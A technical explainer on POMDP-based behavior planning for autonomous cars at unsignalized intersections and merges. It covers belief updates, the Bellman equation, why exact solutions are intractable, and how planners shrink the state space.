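# POMDP planning for autonomous driving at intersections and merges: why exact solutions are intractable and how approximations work

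## The driving problem and the POMDP model

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model for making a series of decisions with incomplete information about the situation. In automated driving, engineers use it to plan the behavior of a car, called the ego car, among human drivers whose intentions no sensor can measure. The model defines the best action given everything the ego car has observed so far. Nobody can compute that action exactly for realistic traffic, so most research in the field is about approximations.

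Suppose the ego car has to turn left from a side road onto a main road at a T-junction without traffic lights, and a car with right of way is coming from the left. If that car goes straight on, it will cross the ego car's path. If it turns right into the side road, the ego car could have pulled out without waiting for it. In a merge into a single lane of dense traffic where no gap is long enough, the ego car can get in only if a driver in that lane drops back, and only some drivers will.

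### What the ego car does not know

Hubmann's doctoral thesis, *Belief State Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and BMW, 2021), distinguishes several kinds of uncertainty in such scenes. The ego car does not know which route another car will take, how fast it will go, or whether its driver will respond to the ego car, for example by yielding. Measurements of position and speed are noisy. Parts of the road are also out of sight, so there may be an approaching car that the sensors have not detected.

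Better sensors reduce the noise, but they help much less with another driver's route or willingness to yield. These are hidden variables, which the planner can only infer from how the car moves. The evidence is often ambiguous at first. For example, a driver who is about to turn off will brake, but so will a cautious driver who intends to go straight.

A planner can try to stay safe by avoiding everything that might happen. It predicts every route and speed for every car, treats all these predictions as obstacles, and looks for a path between them. But the space the predictions cover grows with each additional car and each second of looking ahead. Eventually they block every way forward, and the planner can only keep the car still. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, calls this the freezing robot problem and points out that a feasible path typically does exist when the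 robot freezes.

Trautman argues that planners freeze in crowds because they ignore how people make room for one another, and that the usual remedy of predicting each person's movement more accurately does not fix this. He tested the idea with a robot in a Caltech dining hall over 488 runs. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his fullest cooperative model. That figure does not carry over to roads, because cars cannot step aside as pedestrians do, but the same mechanism applies to merges where a gap opens only because another driver reacts.

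At the T-junction, by contrast, the space already exists in one of the two possible futures, and the ego car will find out within a few seconds which one it is in. A planner that avoids freezing therefore must represent both how other drivers react and what information it will have later, and a POMDP can do this.

### The parts of the model

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, drew on operations research to set out the model in essentially the form that driving research still uses. For concrete values one can turn to Bouton, Cosgun and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections*, who modeled left and right turns at an unsignalized T-junction. The parts are these:

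- S, the set of states. A state s describes the whole scene at one moment, hidden variables included. Bouton and colleagues record the position, orientation, speed and acceleration of every car, plus a label for each other driver: holding speed, or holding a constant acceleration.
- A, the set of actions. Their ego car follows a given path and chooses among four accelerations: −4, −2, 0 and 2 m/s². It chooses anew every 0.25 seconds.
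- T(s, a, s′) = P(s′ | s, a), the transition model. It gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- O, the set of observations, and Z(s′, a, o) = P(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o on reaching s′. In their simulations, the measured positions and speeds of other cars have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 m and 0.1 m/s.
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s. Their ego car earns a reward for completing the turn, pays a little for each action and pays heavily for a collision.
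- b₀, the starting probabilities of the states, and γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. For a task that ends, one also fixes a horizon, the number of decisions or seconds the planner looks ahead.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state therefore includes hidden variables such as a car's route, because position and speed alone do not determine the probabilities of where the car goes next. Adding the route comes much closer to determining them.

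Hubmann's intersection model describes each other car by its path, chosen from a list of candidates on the map, its distance along that path, and its speed. The observation contains the car's speed and map coordinates instead of its distance along the path, because that distance cannot be measured without knowing the path. For merging, Hubmann replaces the hidden path with a hidden label that is 1 if the driver will yield to a merge attempt and 0 if not. In *HyPlan* (2025), a learning-assisted driving planner, the hidden part of the state includes each road user's goal. Its observation model accounts for occlusion by letting the ego car observe another road user's position only if nothing blocks the view.

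The transition model also needs some account of how people drive. A common choice is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It gives a driver's acceleration as

c · [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (g₀ / g)²]

where c is the driver's maximum acceleration, v the speed, v₀ the desired speed, g the gap to the car ahead and g₀ the gap the driver wants, which grows with speed and with the rate of closing in. On an empty road the last term vanishes and the driver speeds up towards v₀; when the gap is too short, that term dominates and the driver brakes. Hubmann turns the formula into a model of yielding by changing which car counts as the one ahead: a driver who yields treats the merging ego car as the leader.

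The reward function determines how much collision risk the planner accepts to save a second of waiting. Its designers choose the weights, so a policy that is optimal for the POMDP is optimal only for those weights and may not balance safety and delay well. Hubmann's intersection planner penalizes a collision by 10,000 and applies far smaller penalties for accelerating or straying from the desired speed. When Bouton and colleagues raised the penalty on each action, their planner crossed sooner but collided more often.

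### The belief and how observations change it

Since the ego car cannot see the state, it works with a belief, which assigns a probability b(s) to every possible state s. A planner that considered only the most likely state would pull out in front of a car from the left that will probably turn off but might continue straight. As Kaelbling and colleagues explain, a correctly computed belief contains everything in the past actions and observations that bears on the present state, so the ego car can discard the history.

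After taking action a and observing o, the ego car computes the new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = Z(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum gives the predicted probability of arriving at s′ from all possible previous states. Multiplying by Z corrects this prediction, raising the probability of states in which the observation was likely and lowering that of the others. The denominator is the total probability of seeing o, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

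In a simple merge example with two possible states, the driver beside the ego car either will yield or will not. The probability of yielding is p = 0.8, and the state does not change. The ego car can "go" or "wait" at each of two decisions, with no discounting. Going ends the episode. Waiting carries a small penalty but lets the ego car see whether the driver slows down.

| | Driver yields | Driver does not yield |
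|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reward for "go" | 10 | −100 |
| Reward for "wait" | −1 | −1 |
| Probability of seeing the driver slow | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The three rewards match those of the Tiger problem, a textbook POMDP about choosing between two doors. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) uses the Tiger problem as its running example.

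Suppose the ego car waits and the driver slows. The probability that the driver means to yield and slows is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The probability that the driver slows without meaning to yield is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The total probability of slowing is therefore 0.66, and p, the belief that the driver means to yield, rises to 0.64 / 0.66, or about 0.97. If the driver does not slow, the corresponding probabilities are 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and p falls to 0.16 / 0.34, or about 0.47.

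After one observation, the ego car's belief is either fairly strong or close to even odds, but never certain. The belief changes because the two kinds of driver behave differently. A driver who will yield is eight times as likely to slow, so seeing the other car slow multiplies the odds of yielding by eight, from 4:1 to 32:1. If both kinds slowed equally often, the observation would not change the odds. On a real road, the ego car has some influence over how differently they behave. A driver who sees no sign of a merge attempt has no reason to react to one, so Hubmann's planner moves the car up beside a gap partly to reveal what the driver behind the gap will do.

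### Policies and the Bellman equation

A solution to a POMDP is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every belief. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, and it obeys a recursive equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Write Vₜ(b) for the expected reward from belief b when t decisions remain and the ego car makes all of them optimally. Then

Vₜ(b) = max over a of [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) Vₜ₋₁(b′) ]

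Here R(b, a) is the reward for action a averaged over the belief, Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), and b′ is the belief that follows from b, a and o by the update above. With one decision left, V₁(b) is the highest average immediate reward. With two left, the planner computes V₁ at each belief it might hold next and weights each value by the probability of reaching that belief. In the merge, for example, waiting leads to p = 0.97 with probability 0.66 and to p = 0.47 with probability 0.34. The policy selects the action that attains the maximum at each belief.

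In the equation, information is valuable only because the ego car's later decisions can depend on it, and the sum over observations accounts for this value. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that the model does not separate acting from gathering information, since every action can do some of both. Lauri and colleagues give the example of a car trying to get through an unsignalized intersection quickly. It may have to slow down at first to learn what other road users intend, and reach the far side sooner as a result.

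The equation has to hold at every belief in a continuous space, so solving it exactly for a realistic scene is intractable.

### Open-loop and closed-loop planning

Many planners avoid the sum over observations. Open-loop planning fixes one sequence of actions in advance, on the assumption that nothing new will be learned while the car carries it out. Closed-loop planning takes into account that later observations will change later actions. For two decisions without discounting, an open-loop planner computes

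max over a₁ and a₂ of [ R(b, a₁) + Σₒ P(o | b, a₁) R(b′, a₂) ]

and a closed-loop planner computes

max over a₁ of [ R(b, a₁) + Σₒ P(o | b, a₁) · max over a₂ of R(b′, a₂) ]

The two versions differ only in where the second maximum appears. The open-loop version uses one a₂ for every observation, while the closed-loop version chooses a₂ separately for each. A closed-loop planner could still choose the same a₂ every time, so its result is never worse if the model is correct. In the merge, the open-loop planner can consider "wait, then go" and "wait, then wait", but not "wait, then go if the driver slows".

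Hubmann describes two options for an open-loop planner facing several predictions. It can plan around all of them, which is safe but slow, or around only the most likely ones, which is quicker but no longer guarantees safety. In practice, such planners replan many times a second and so respond to new measurements, and Hubmann acknowledges that this works in many simpler situations. But each new plan still assumes that the current uncertainty will last, so the car may brake for a conflict that measurements over the next two seconds would have ruled out.

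Hubmann compared the approaches in a simulated left turn at a T-junction. One car was approaching from the left and could go straight on or turn off. Another was approaching from the right, and the ego car had to decide whether to pull out ahead of it. After nine seconds, the route of the car from the left was still uncertain. The POMDP planner slowed slightly, which kept both options open and gave it time for more measurements. At twelve seconds, the evidence for a right turn was strong enough, and the ego car pulled out ahead of the car from the left. The open-loop planner, which had to allow for both routes, slowed too much and missed that gap. The POMDP planner drove almost as well as one that knew about the right turn from the start. This was a single run in which the car from the left did turn off, so it is weak evidence of the average gain. But the advantage came, as the equations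 imply, from taking into account the information that later measurements would provide.

### Where the planner sits in the car

A POMDP planner of this kind is one layer in a larger system. Perception software turns raw sensor data into a list of tracked objects, and prediction software estimates what they will do. The planner decides on behavior, such as whether to pull out before or after an approaching car. Its coarse actions would make the ride jerky, so Hubmann passes the most probable trajectory in the policy to a trajectory planner, which smooths it. A controller then steers the car along the smoothed path. The behavior planner looks ahead about ten seconds and the trajectory planner about three.

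There is less agreement on where prediction should end and planning begin. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a planner from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the carmaker Li Auto, takes its belief from a separate trajectory predictor, which supplies several possible futures for the surrounding cars. Within each sampled future, those cars keep to their predicted trajectories whatever the ego car does, and the IDM governs only the ego car's own speed. Hubmann simulates the other drivers inside the planner, where they can react. The difference may be small when the other car has right of way and will not brake. But when a merge depends on another driver making room, a planner with fixed trajectories can find a gap only if the predicted trajectories already include one.

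## Why an exact solution is out of reach

The computation needed to solve the Bellman equation exactly grows with the number of states, because a belief has an entry for each state. It also grows with the number of possible sequences of actions and observations up to the planning horizon. At an ordinary intersection, either kind of growth is enough to make an exact solution intractable.

### The number of states

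An intersection has the ego car and three others, and the model divides each car's path into 100 positions and its speed into 15 levels, with 2 possible routes for each of the other cars. The ego car can be in 100 × 15 = 1,500 states and each other car in 3,000, which gives 1,500 × 3,000³, or about 4 × 10¹³, joint states. A belief assigns a probability to each joint state, so it has about 4 × 10¹³ dimensions and, at eight bytes per probability, takes up about 320 terabytes. One more car would multiply the storage by 3,000.

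A solver could try to cover the set of all possible beliefs with a grid. In the merge example, the belief is one number p, and a grid with steps of 0.1 has 11 points. With the same steps, the grid has 19,448 points for 8 states and about 4 × 10¹³ for 100 states. Steps of 0.1 are also too coarse for 100 states, because most of the probabilities would round to zero. To keep the total rounding error constant, the steps must shrink as the number of states rises, and the grid then grows exponentially. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) follows earlier work in calling this exponential growth the curse of dimensionality.

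### The number of histories

A planner can avoid the grid by working forward from the ego car's current belief. Each step allows |A| actions and |O| observations, so n steps produce (|A||O|)ⁿ possible histories. The T-junction model of Bouton and colleagues has four accelerations. If the planner sorts all possible measurements into only 10 kinds, eight steps give 40⁸, or about 6.6 × 10¹², histories. At a quarter of a second per decision, eight steps cover two seconds of driving.

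This exponential growth is the curse of history. It hardly matters when the state is visible, because all histories that lead to the same state can share one calculation from there on. When some variables are hidden, histories that end with the same visible state may still need separate calculations. For example, two histories may both end with another car 30 metres from the junction at 8 m/s, but if that car braked steadily in one and held its speed in the other, the ego car should hold different beliefs about the other car's route. Dobson and colleagues point out that a planner can use discretized beliefs instead of histories, but it then faces the curse of dimensionality.

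### What exact value iteration computes

A conditional plan is a tree of decisions. It specifies a first action, then a second action for each observation that might follow, and so on. A plan of depth n has 1 + |O| + … + |O|ⁿ⁻¹ = (|O|ⁿ − 1)/(|O| − 1) decision points, and any of the |A| actions can stand at each. The number of different plans is therefore

|A|^((|O|ⁿ − 1)/(|O| − 1))

With four actions it grows as follows:

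| Depth | Plans with 2 observations | Plans with 10 observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 64 | about 4.2 million |
| 3 | 16,384 | about 7 × 10⁶⁶ |
| 5 | about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | about 3 × 10⁶⁶⁸⁹ |

A planner can find the best action for a single belief without listing these plans, because the Bellman equation gives the best action at each point of the tree separately. Exact value iteration is a larger task because it computes the optimal value for every belief at once. For each plan, it stores an alpha-vector, a list of the plan's expected reward in each state. The plan's value at a belief is the average of these entries, weighted by the belief's probabilities. The optimal value at that belief is the highest such average over all plans.

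The merge example is small enough to work through. With two decisions, two actions and two observations, the formula gives eight plans, but going ends the episode, so the four that begin with "go" are the same. That leaves five:

| Plan | Driver yields | Driver does not yield |
|---|---|---|
| Go at once | 10 | −100 |
| Wait, then go only if the driver slows | 6.8 | −11.9 |
| Wait twice | −2 | −2 |
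| Wait, then go in any case | 9 | −101 |
| Wait, then go only if the driver does not slow | 0.2 | −91.1 |

At the starting belief of p = 0.8, going at once has a value of −12, waiting twice has a value of −2, and waiting to see whether the driver slows has a value of 3.06. Waiting to see is the best plan for any p between about 0.53 and 0.96. Waiting twice is best below that range, and going at once is best above it.

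The last two plans in the table are not the best choice at any belief. Solvers prune such dominated plans, which leaves three vectors here. To add a decision, the solver combines each first action with one surviving plan for each observation. As Lauri and colleagues explain, this produces up to |A| · N^|O| new vectors from N old ones. With four actions and ten observations, the three vectors here would produce 236,196 candidates.

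Pruning often removes most plans, but it must keep any plan that is the best one at some belief, and in the worst case that is all of them. Each remaining plan's vector also needs an entry for every state, so at the four-car intersection each vector takes another 320 terabytes. Lauri and colleagues consider exact methods suitable for problems with up to a few dozen states.

### Finite horizons: PSPACE-completeness

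Complexity theory gives strong reasons to doubt that any algorithm can avoid all this enumeration for POMDPs in general. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some policy for a given POMDP achieves an expected total reward at least as high as a given target, over a finite horizon no longer than the description of the model. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem belongs to this class, and a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class.

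The problem is in PSPACE because a program can go through the tree of histories one branch at a time, keeping only the current branch and some running totals in memory. This takes little memory but exponential time.

The proof of hardness turns a logical puzzle into a POMDP. The puzzle asks, "Is there a value of x₁ such that, for every value of x₂, there is a value of x₃ …, such that all of these clauses are true?" In the POMDP, a random draw first picks one clause, and the planner never learns which. The planner then sets x₁, observes a randomly chosen value of x₂, sets x₃, and so on. At the end, the planner receives a penalty if the chosen clause is false. Since any clause could have been chosen, the planner can rule out a penalty only by making every clause true for all possible values of the random variables. A policy with an expected penalty of zero therefore exists exactly when the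 answer to the puzzle is yes.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also classified the complexity of two simpler problems. If the state is fully visible, dynamic programming finds the best policy in polynomial time. If there are no observations, the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution is then a single sequence of actions, which is quick to check, but no known algorithm always finds one quickly. An open-loop planner solves a problem of this kind. If later actions can depend on observations, even writing down a solution may take exponential space.

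Computing the policy before the drive would not avoid this difficulty. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that a car with polynomial time and memory on board most likely could not carry out an optimal policy, even after unlimited precomputation. Requiring the policy to have a short description helps only somewhat. According to its abstract, *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* places the problem of finding such a policy in a class lower than PSPACE that still contains every problem in NP.

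Allowing a small error does not help in general either. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, note that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the 1987 theorem rules out only extremely accurate approximations, but that later authors proved PSPACE-hardness for a constant error too.

### Infinite horizons: undecidability

A POMDP with an infinite horizon has no last decision to work back from, and no general algorithm can solve it exactly. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every such POMDP, whether some policy has an expected total reward above a given threshold. The problem is undecidable with or without discounting.

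Their proof starts from probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a string of symbols and moves at random among a finite number of states, with probabilities that depend on the symbol. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can decide, for every automaton, whether some string leads it to an accepting state with a probability above a given threshold. This becomes a planning problem if each symbol is an action, the state is hidden, and a plan succeeds when it ends in an accepting state. A plan is then a string, so an algorithm that could decide whether a good enough plan exists could also decide whether a good enough string exists. The problem is undecidable because the string can be of any length, and this holds even with only a handful of states.

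Discounting still makes approximation possible. If no single reward or penalty exceeds R_max in size, everything after the first n decisions changes the total by at most γⁿ R_max / (1 − γ), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A planner can therefore choose n large enough to meet any permitted error and solve the finite problem. Lauri and colleagues give a practical stopping rule. If planning one more decision ahead changes no belief's value by more than ε, the resulting values are within γε / (1 − γ) of the optimum.

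This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns an exact comparison with the threshold. A long enough calculation will show that the optimal value is above the threshold if it is, but if the two are equal, better approximations only get closer to the threshold without settling the question. Without discounting, distant rewards keep their full weight, so there is no point at which the calculation can safely stop. The 1999 paper extended undecidability to approximation without specifying the objectives, and the journal version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), specifies undiscounted ones.

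For driving, the guarantee that approximation is possible has little practical use. With a discount factor of 0.95, a collision penalty of 10,000 and a permitted error of 1, the formula gives a horizon of 238 decisions. Over that horizon, 40 combinations of action and observation at each step produce about 10³⁸¹ histories. Planners that look ten seconds ahead have a finite horizon, so PSPACE-hardness affects them but undecidability does not.

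### Problems that are easier than the worst case

These theorems apply to algorithms that must handle every possible POMDP, including ones built to encode logical puzzles. Golowich and colleagues observe that in the simpler of the 1987 constructions, the planner receives no information about the hidden state. An ego car that measures positions to within about ten centimetres has much more information. It is therefore useful to ask which properties make a POMDP easier to solve and whether traffic has them.

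One possible property is that the ego car can reach only a limited range of beliefs. In *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, Hsu, Lee and Rong measured this range with a covering number, which is the smallest number of balls of radius δ needed to contain every belief reachable from the starting one. The distance between two beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities.

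Hsu and colleagues proved that, with discounting, a planner can approximate the optimal value at the starting belief in time polynomial in the covering number. Their algorithm searches forward through actions and observations and keeps a list of the beliefs it has evaluated at each depth. When it reaches a belief within δ of one on the list, it reuses the stored value and stops searching that branch. The covering number therefore limits how many beliefs it expands at each depth, while discounting limits how deep it has to search. The error from reusing a value is bounded because the optimal value changes by at most R_max / (1 − γ) times the distance between two beliefs.

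The main example is Tag, in which a robot chases a moving target on a grid of 29 cells. Tag has 870 states, and researchers considered it a hard test when it appeared, but within two years a solver found an approximate solution in under a minute. The reachable beliefs span at least 860 dimensions, so low dimension does not explain the speed. But the robot always knows its own position, so each belief is spread over at most about 30 states, and the covering number is far smaller than one would expect for 870 dimensions. *Covering Number as a Complexity Measure for POMDP Planning and Learning* reports that the covering number predicted difficulty far better than the number of states on several small benchmarks.

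Hsu and colleagues proved that the problem remains NP-hard even when the optimal policy visits few beliefs. In their construction, a searcher looks for a target hidden in a network, and the best route visits every node once. The route passes through few beliefs, but finding it requires solving a routing problem known to be hard. The problem also remains NP-hard when a short list of alpha-vectors can represent an optimal policy, so it can be hard even if very few plans would survive pruning. Given a good set of beliefs in advance, the calculation takes polynomial time, and point-based methods try to find such a set by sampling.

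Golowich and colleagues looked instead at how informative each observation is. They call a POMDP observable if, for some fixed κ > 0, any two beliefs about the current state give observation probabilities that are at least κ times as far apart as the beliefs are. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise satisfies this with κ = 1/2.

For such problems they found an algorithm that comes within ε of the optimum in time

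n · (|O||A|)^(C · log(|S|n/ε) / κ⁴)

where n is the horizon in steps and C is a constant. This is quasipolynomial: the exponent grows, but only as a logarithm. The algorithm works because informative observations gradually correct a wrong belief. The expected distance between the correct belief and one that started from complete ignorance is at most (1 − κ⁴)ᵗ |S| after t steps, so the planner needs to remember only a limited number of recent steps. The authors also proved that no algorithm can do much better, assuming that certain logical problems take exponential time.

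### Do these conditions hold at an intersection?

Observability fails at an intersection because the other car's route is hidden. Before their paths separate, a car that will turn and one that will continue can have the same position and speed. The ego car then receives any given measurement with the same probability in both cases, so κ is zero. The other car's movement over several steps gives evidence about its route, but the condition applies only to a single step. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a multi-step version would work.

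Even where the condition holds, the guarantee may be too weak for driving. With κ = 1/2 and 4 × 10¹³ states, the above bound on the expected error takes 522 steps to fall below 0.1, or more than two minutes at four decisions per second. Beliefs may well converge faster in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

Dobson and colleagues replaced observability with a weaker condition. A POMDP is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from one observation is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. If no observation is compatible with more than m states, a random guess among those states achieves ρ = 1/m. When three cars at an intersection can each take one of two routes, an accurate measurement of their positions and speeds leaves eight possibilities, so the intersection is ρ-decodable with ρ of about 1/8. Dobson and colleagues proved that a quasipolynomial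 algorithm exists for any fixed ρ.

The algorithm remembers the last (2/ρ) · log(4n²/ε) steps, or the whole history if that is shorter. For ten seconds of driving with 40 decisions, each with a reward between 0 and 1, and a permitted error of 1 in the total reward, the formula gives 141 steps. This is longer than the whole history, so the planner would still have to remember every step.

The result is much worse when a car is fully hidden. Suppose a building conceals 20 of the 100 positions on a side road. A car there could have any of 15 speeds and either route, or there could be no car, so 601 possibilities all produce the same observation, an empty view. No guessing rule can have a ρ above 1/601, and the formula then gives more than 10,000 steps. The covering number may give a better result in this case, because a given series of ego actions leads to only one belief per step as long as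 nothing appears, and once the car comes into view its position is known.

By that measure, the visible parts of the scene also help greatly. The four cars have 1,500⁴, or about 5 × 10¹², combinations of position and speed. If the ego car measures these exactly, each belief is spread over only the eight combinations of routes. Hsu and colleagues' bound for fully observed variables then becomes 5 × 10¹² · (8/δ)⁸. Without the measurements, the exponent would be 4 × 10¹³ instead of 8. However, the bound assumes exact measurements on a grid, and real positions and speeds are continuous. Zhang and Liu note that many theoretical results for discrete POMDPs do not yet extend to continuous states, although they analyze some cases with their own covering number.

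A large collision penalty also requires a very small δ. With the discount factor of 0.95, penalty of 10,000 and permitted error of 1 used above, δ must be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. Covering the full range of probabilities that a single driver will yield then takes more than seven million balls.

Driving problems are most manageable when the hidden part is small and does not change. Golowich and colleagues describe planning as straightforward when everything is visible except which of two fixed versions of the problem the planner is in, because the belief then adds just one number, p, to the visible state. The versions in their example differ only in the rewards, but the belief has the same form in a merge with one driver who either will yield or will not. Two cars have 2.25 million combinations of position and speed. With 101 possible values of p for each combination, there are about 230 million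 beliefs, which a computer can handle before the drive. For the four-car intersection, even a coarse grid with steps of 0.1 over the eight route combinations gives about 10¹⁷ beliefs. Most of the computation at that scale comes from positions and speeds the ego car can see, and more compact descriptions of the scene can reduce it.

### The cost compared with the planning cycle

Suppose the planner must make a new decision every 100 to 200 milliseconds. Even if it could evaluate a billion histories per second, the 6.6 × 10¹² histories in the eight-step example would take about an hour and 50 minutes. That speed is a generous assumption, since each history involves simulating four cars. In that time, the planner would need to make more than 30,000 decisions.

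In 200 milliseconds the same computer could evaluate 2 × 10⁸ histories, enough for five decisions, or 1.25 seconds of driving. A ten-second horizon at the same decision rate has 40 decisions and about 10⁶⁴ histories. A computer a thousand times faster would reach only seven decisions. Hubmann therefore treats the exact solution as intractable and looks for a good enough approximation while the car is driving.

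Simplifying the problem can extend the planner's lookahead more than faster hardware can. If the planner distinguished two kinds of observation instead of ten, the original computer could plan nine decisions ahead within the 200-millisecond limit. If each decision also lasted one second instead of a quarter of a second, those nine decisions would cover most of the ten-second horizon, but the ego car could then change its acceleration only once a second.

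## Representing the scene with fewer states

The count of 4 × 10¹³ joint states for an intersection with four cars is already based on a compact description of each car. A planner can shrink the problem further by keeping probabilities only for what its sensors cannot measure, ignoring some cars, treating the rest one at a time, or representing everything behind a building with one variable. Each reduction relies on an assumption about traffic that is sometimes wrong.

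### Distance along a mapped route

The T-junction planner of Bouton and colleagues uses five continuous variables for each car. A grid with 100 values for each of the two position coordinates, 20 for heading, 15 for speed and 10 for acceleration would give one car 30 million possible physical states. Hubmann keeps only speed and distance along a route, which gives 1,500 states at the same resolution. For four cars, the number of continuous variables falls from 20 to 8.

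Both planners use sampling instead of building such a grid. The shorter description still helps them, because each simulated car moves along a line and they can check for a conflict between two cars by comparing arrival times. In Hubmann's model, another driver brakes by an extra 1.5 m/s² if their route crosses the ego car's and the ego car would reach the crossing point one to five seconds before them.

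The route label lets the planner recover much of the information that the state description omits. The heading comes from the map, and the acceleration comes from the Intelligent Driver Model and a reference speed for each point on the route. In a bend, the reference speed is at most √(a/κ), where a is the sideways acceleration a driver tolerates and κ is the curvature. With a tolerance of 2 m/s² and a turning radius of 10 metres, this gives about 4.5 m/s. A simulated car therefore brakes before the bend if it is going to turn, but not if it is going straight. Bouton and colleagues' two simple motion models cannot predict this braking, and Hubmann considers those models a limitation of the Bouton planner.

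The description assumes that cars stay on the routes in the map and that the list of routes is complete. A driver who makes a U-turn, pulls over to park or swings out around a cyclist follows none of the listed routes. Bayes' rule cannot assign any probability to a missing route, so the belief settles on whichever listed route fits the measurements best, even if the fit is poor. Hubmann also holds each driver's route fixed within a plan. Bouton and colleagues assume no knowledge of other drivers' routes and let each driver switch between the two motion models at any step, so their planner can respond to a driver's change of mind sooner than Hubmann's.

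The planner has to add lateral position back to the state for maneuvers where it matters. For lane changes, Hubmann adds the ego car's lateral position. At intersections, the ego car normally keeps to one given path, so the state can omit its lateral position, and the planner also has fewer actions to consider.

### A belief over the hidden variables only

In a model with mixed observability, the planner splits the state into a visible part x, such as the cars' positions and speeds, which it treats as known, and a hidden part y, such as their routes. The belief then needs only one probability for each value of y. After action a leads to the new visible state x′, the update is

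b′(y′) ∝ Σ_y P(x′, y′ | x, y, a) b(y)

where ∝ means that the planner rescales the results to add up to one. If the hidden part does not change, as with a fixed route, each old probability is simply multiplied by how well that route predicted the movement.

On the grid used above, a scene with an ego car and two other drivers, each with two possible routes, has 1,500 × 3,000², or 13.5 billion, joint states. Given the measured positions and speeds, only four of these remain possible, so a belief over the scene needs only four entries, one each for both drivers turning, only the first turning, only the second turning, and neither turning.

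Storing one probability for each driver is enough only while the drivers are independent. Suppose one car follows another, and the leader will turn with probability 0.2 and the follower with probability 0.5. If the follower then brakes, its driver may be about to turn, or may have noticed the leader's indicator, which the ego car cannot see.

| Leader | Follower | Probability before | Probability of braking | Probability after |
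|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | Turns | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| Turns | Goes straight | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| Goes straight | Turns | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Goes straight | Goes straight | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

The probability that the follower turns rises to 0.71, and the probability that the leader turns rises to 0.29, although the leader has done nothing yet. If the leader then turns off, that explains the follower's braking, and the follower's probability of turning returns to 0.5. A planner that had stored the two probabilities separately would still have the follower at 0.71. With two routes per driver, the joint belief doubles in size with each added driver, so ten drivers have 1,024 combinations.

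Hubmann describes an earlier planner for merging at a T-junction that used mixed observability and predicted the other driver's behavior from an intended route and a level of aggressiveness. Bouton and colleagues treat only the ego car's state as known exactly. For every other car, they keep a normal distribution over its physical state and a probability for each of the two motion models. A filter runs both models side by side and shifts probability towards the one whose predictions fit the measurements better.

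Treating measurements as exact does little harm when the errors are small. A car 40 metres away at 8 m/s arrives in five seconds, and an error of 0.1 m/s changes that by about 0.06 seconds. With an error of 1 m/s, the car could arrive in anywhere from 4.4 to 5.7 seconds, which may decide whether a gap is long enough. When Hubmann added noise to the planner's model, both in the other drivers' movements and in the measurements, the policies became more cautious and branched more often. A planner that leaves this noise out therefore tends to drive more boldly than the measurements justify. Hubmann also allows for the perception software matching a car to the wrong lane. Simulated observations can place a car on the wrong route, with a probability that depends on how far the car is from that route's expected position and how much its speed differs from the route's reference speed.

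In *Efficient POMDP Behavior Planning for Autonomous Driving in Dense Urban Environments*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues remove even the positions and speeds of other road users from the changing part of the state. They describe each road user only by an intention, such as turning left or right. Before planning starts, prediction software works out where each intention would take that road user. The planner stores the results in a stack of grid maps, one for each time step. Each cell records the intentions and the occupancy probability, and the planner checks for collisions by looking up the cells under the ego car. This reduces the four-car intersection to 12,000 states per time step (1,500 ego states times eight combinations of routes).

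The planner also assigns some risk to the cells around a predicted car, to allow for errors in measurement and prediction. With the paper's settings, the occupancy probability is 0.61 one metre ahead of or behind the car and half a metre to the side. The predictions stay fixed for the whole planning cycle, as in *Vec-QMDP*, so this planner can also miss a gap that would open only in response to the ego car.

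### Leaving cars out

On a grid, removing one car divides the number of joint states by 3,000. The planner can easily rule out cars that have already passed the point where their route crosses the ego car's, cars whose routes never cross or join the ego car's, and cars too far away to arrive in time. At 50 km/h a car covers 139 metres in ten seconds, so a planner with a ten-second horizon can ignore cars well beyond that distance unless they are speeding.

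The test also has to include indirect effects. A pedestrian on a crosswalk beyond the junction may never come near the ego car's path but can make an oncoming driver stop, which opens a gap. A slow van can hold up the car behind it. If the planner drops the pedestrian or the van from the state, it will mispredict a car that it has kept.

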